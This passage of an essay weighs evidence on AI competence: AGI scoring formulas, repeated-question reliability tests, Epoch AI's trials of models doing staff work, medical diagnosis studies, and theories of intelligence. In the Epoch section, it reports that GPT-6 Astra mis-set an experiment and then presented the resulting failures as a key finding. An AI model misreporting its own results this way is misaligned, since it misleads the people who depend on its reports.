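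Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth. As a result, GPT-5 earned almost as many points for hearing and speech as for reasoning, which seems odd for a system that most people used by typing. No set of weights would suit every purpose, since a translator and a laboratory assistant need different abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because it lets a strength make up for a complete failure elsewhere. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

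score = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Each *s* is the score for one ability, and *p* determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores count for more. For example, a system with scores of 90 and 10 on two abilities gets 50 when *p* is 1, 30 as *p* approaches 0, and 18 when *p* is −1. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 whatever the value of *p*.

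Fourati averages over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score to 24 percent, from a total of 58 percent in the version of the scores Fourati used, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 percent.

The principle is reasonable, but the figures depend heavily on how the formula treats a zero. At *p* = 0 the formula multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for storage should make the whole result zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks and gets 16 percent. Replacing the zero with 1 percent of full marks, still a very low score, would give about 39 percent.

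Fourati also points out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of abstract puzzles. That is weak support because percentages on different tests don't measure the same thing.

The latest system in the published table is GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, suggest that reasoning scores would now be higher. Whether storage has improved depends mostly on whether saved notes count as memory.

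Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, uses a looser standard. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), AGI means being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This definition deliberately leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. Mollick judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets the standard, with gaps that are harder to describe than the simple errors and hallucinations of earlier models.

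### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

AI systems now rarely make simple errors, but they still make some. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions on topics like school arithmetic and basic logic, each repeated many times. None of the roughly 18 models on its leaderboard was right every time. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no mistakes on 92.4 percent of the groups of easy questions, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

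The top twelve models scored between 99.3 and 100 percent when one right answer among the repeated attempts was enough. So they could solve nearly all the questions, and most of their failures were lapses. A test with one attempt per question would mostly fail to show that these failures were lapses.

A perfect record is a strict standard. If a model has a 99.5 percent chance of getting a question right each time, the chance that it gets the question right 20 times in a row is

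0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

A person repeating the same sums would probably make occasional mistakes too, but small error rates matter in long tasks. With the same 99.5 percent reliability at each step, the chance of completing 200 steps without an error is only about 37 percent. Models can still finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, because they can run the program, see that it fails and fix it. An error in a tax calculation or a contract summary may not cause a visible failure.

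### Models as employees

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In November 2026, six leading models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, fell short of its standard for an employee (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

An earlier round in October used 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and experiment planning. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, but only one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average.

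*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected AI models' work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models were good at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, but worse at work that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research questions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

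One of Astra's mistakes had little to do with a lack of knowledge. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their output length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra could almost certainly have explained, if asked, what happens when the limit is too low, but it didn't identify its own set-up as a possible cause of the strange results.

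Fable 5.1 had a similar problem with design. It had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow, but it put so much information into one chart that the main point was hard to see. A human designer with the same assignment made a simple chart. Knowing the rules of good chart design isn't enough to decide what to leave out of a particular chart.

Models also lack local knowledge, which general knowledge can't replace. In a separate article, Epoch AI went through emails that one of its writers had received and asked why AI hadn't dealt with them. To answer a message about a job, for instance, a system would need to know whether the writer wanted the job and was free to talk. A new employee lacks such information too, but picks it up by working with people. An AI system needs someone to provide the information or access to the right files.

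The test covers only one organisation and leaves out some work that models can already do. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that work. If researchers drop each task that models learn to do, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. The result is good evidence that current models can't replace an Epoch AI researcher, but many employers may need work that is less open-ended.

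### Diagnosing alone and helping a patient

Medicine provides evidence on both sides. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

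Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than the people without a chatbot.

When talking to the chatbots, participants often left out details a doctor would have asked about. The chatbots often suggested several conditions without making clear which mattered, and many participants missed or ignored the right suggestion. In two conversations about the same kind of brain haemorrhage, people described their symptoms in nearly the same way, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. These problems had not shown up in scores on medical exam questions.

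Even when working alone, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time. They named illnesses much more reliably than they judged how urgent they were. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a description could have several relevant conditions but only one recommended action.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now more than two years old. Newer chatbots may well ask better questions, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current products perform.

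A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 provides contrary evidence. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent (Microsoft AI, 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence*).

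These tasks required more than recall, because the system had to decide what it still needed to find out. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version did this. One model played several doctors on a panel. One doctor kept a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chose tests, another looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another watched the costs. The panel was only slightly more accurate than the same model working alone, but it spent about 70 percent less on tests. Both had the same weights, so the saving came from using the same stored knowledge in a more organised way.

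In Bean and colleagues' experiment, ordinary people had to guess what information the chatbot needed, whereas in Microsoft's study the system requested information and a simulated case supplied it. A real patient may misunderstand a question, forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention one.

The comparison with physicians is also limited because the *New England Journal* cases are unusual by design, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. Some of the cases may have been in the model's training data. The emergency cases are better evidence because they are closer to ordinary practice, and the system still did far better than the physicians. Together, the results suggest that a model can have very good diagnostic judgement when the information is reliable and still be of little help to a worried person at home.

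### What counts as competence

Some of the disagreement is about what people should expect from a competent system. François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is not skill itself but efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula is long, but the main idea is roughly

intelligence ∝ skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

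averaged over many tasks. Prior knowledge is in the denominator, so it counts against a system. If two systems play a new game equally well and one needed twice as much knowledge and practice to get there, it has half the score. By this standard, a model's performance on science questions says little about its intelligence, because the model read an enormous amount of science first.

Chollet's definition explains well why a skilled system can fail when a task changes. But it is hard to apply exactly, because nobody knows how to measure everything a model learned in training. It is also less useful to someone who only wants a correct diagnosis and doesn't care how efficiently the system learned to make it.

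The evidence from games is mixed on this measure. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than the human baseline. But Epoch AI tested whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and concluded in July that they struggle to learn from experience (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)).

Mantell and Stewart describe a test with the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old, so models' training data includes a great deal about it. Astra won 98 percent of its games at the basic level but 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent. Models had less information about the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35 percent of games at its hardest level. That level is easier than the original's, and top players win about 95 percent. Astra's skill therefore doesn't come only from text it was trained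 on, but the best human players still win far more often.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare models with writing, printing, markets and libraries, which let people use knowledge that others have gathered. They reject the question of how intelligent a model is. A national library contains far more than any scholar knows, but that doesn't make it able to do a lawyer's job.

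Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, had earlier worked with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy on an experiment about using familiar objects in new ways. They asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which is associated with a compass but doesn't help, and a teapot with a round base. Children and adults chose the teapot more often than the models did.

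The comparison with libraries fits many of the errors that models make. A model can only recall what its training text contained, and it often can't say where a fact came from. But models can help discover proofs that aren't in any book, which a library can't do. Markets are a closer match, since they produce prices that no single trader worked out, but a market can't respond to a surprising test result by asking the patient a question, as a model can. The account explains where models' knowledge comes from more convincingly than what they can do with it.

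Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, concluding that models reproduce the form of judgement without being able to judge, and that they cannot represent truth at all. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and explain their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people referred to events and experience, while the models' explanations drew on patterns in language.

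The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Explanations are weak evidence of how anyone reached a decision, and people's can be wrong too, as when the shoppers praised the quality of identical stockings. Researchers have also found signals inside models that help to separate right answers from wrong ones. These signals are imperfect, but they are evidence against the claim that models have no way to represent truth. Quattrociocchi's practical warning is sounder, because fluent writing can easily make a bad judgement look like a good one.

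Others think that broad knowledge is a large part of competence. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a system's high performance comes mainly from knowledge of its field and less from general methods of reasoning.

Research on people gives this view some support. Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie (1988) had schoolchildren read an account of part of a baseball game and then re-enact it with a model field. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball did better than good readers who knew little about it. Experts often need to reason less because the situation is familiar.

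The same is true of models in some tasks. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, real names made it much easier for GPT-5-mini to navigate between linked pages, but did not help once it had all the documents it needed.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also used "knowledge" broadly, to include methods, rules of thumb and ways of representing a problem as well as facts. That would cover much of what GPT-6 Astra lacked when it mistook a result of its own faulty set-up for a discovery. If knowledge includes knowing when to distrust a result, it may well make up most of competence, but recall tests such as SimpleQA measure very little of it.
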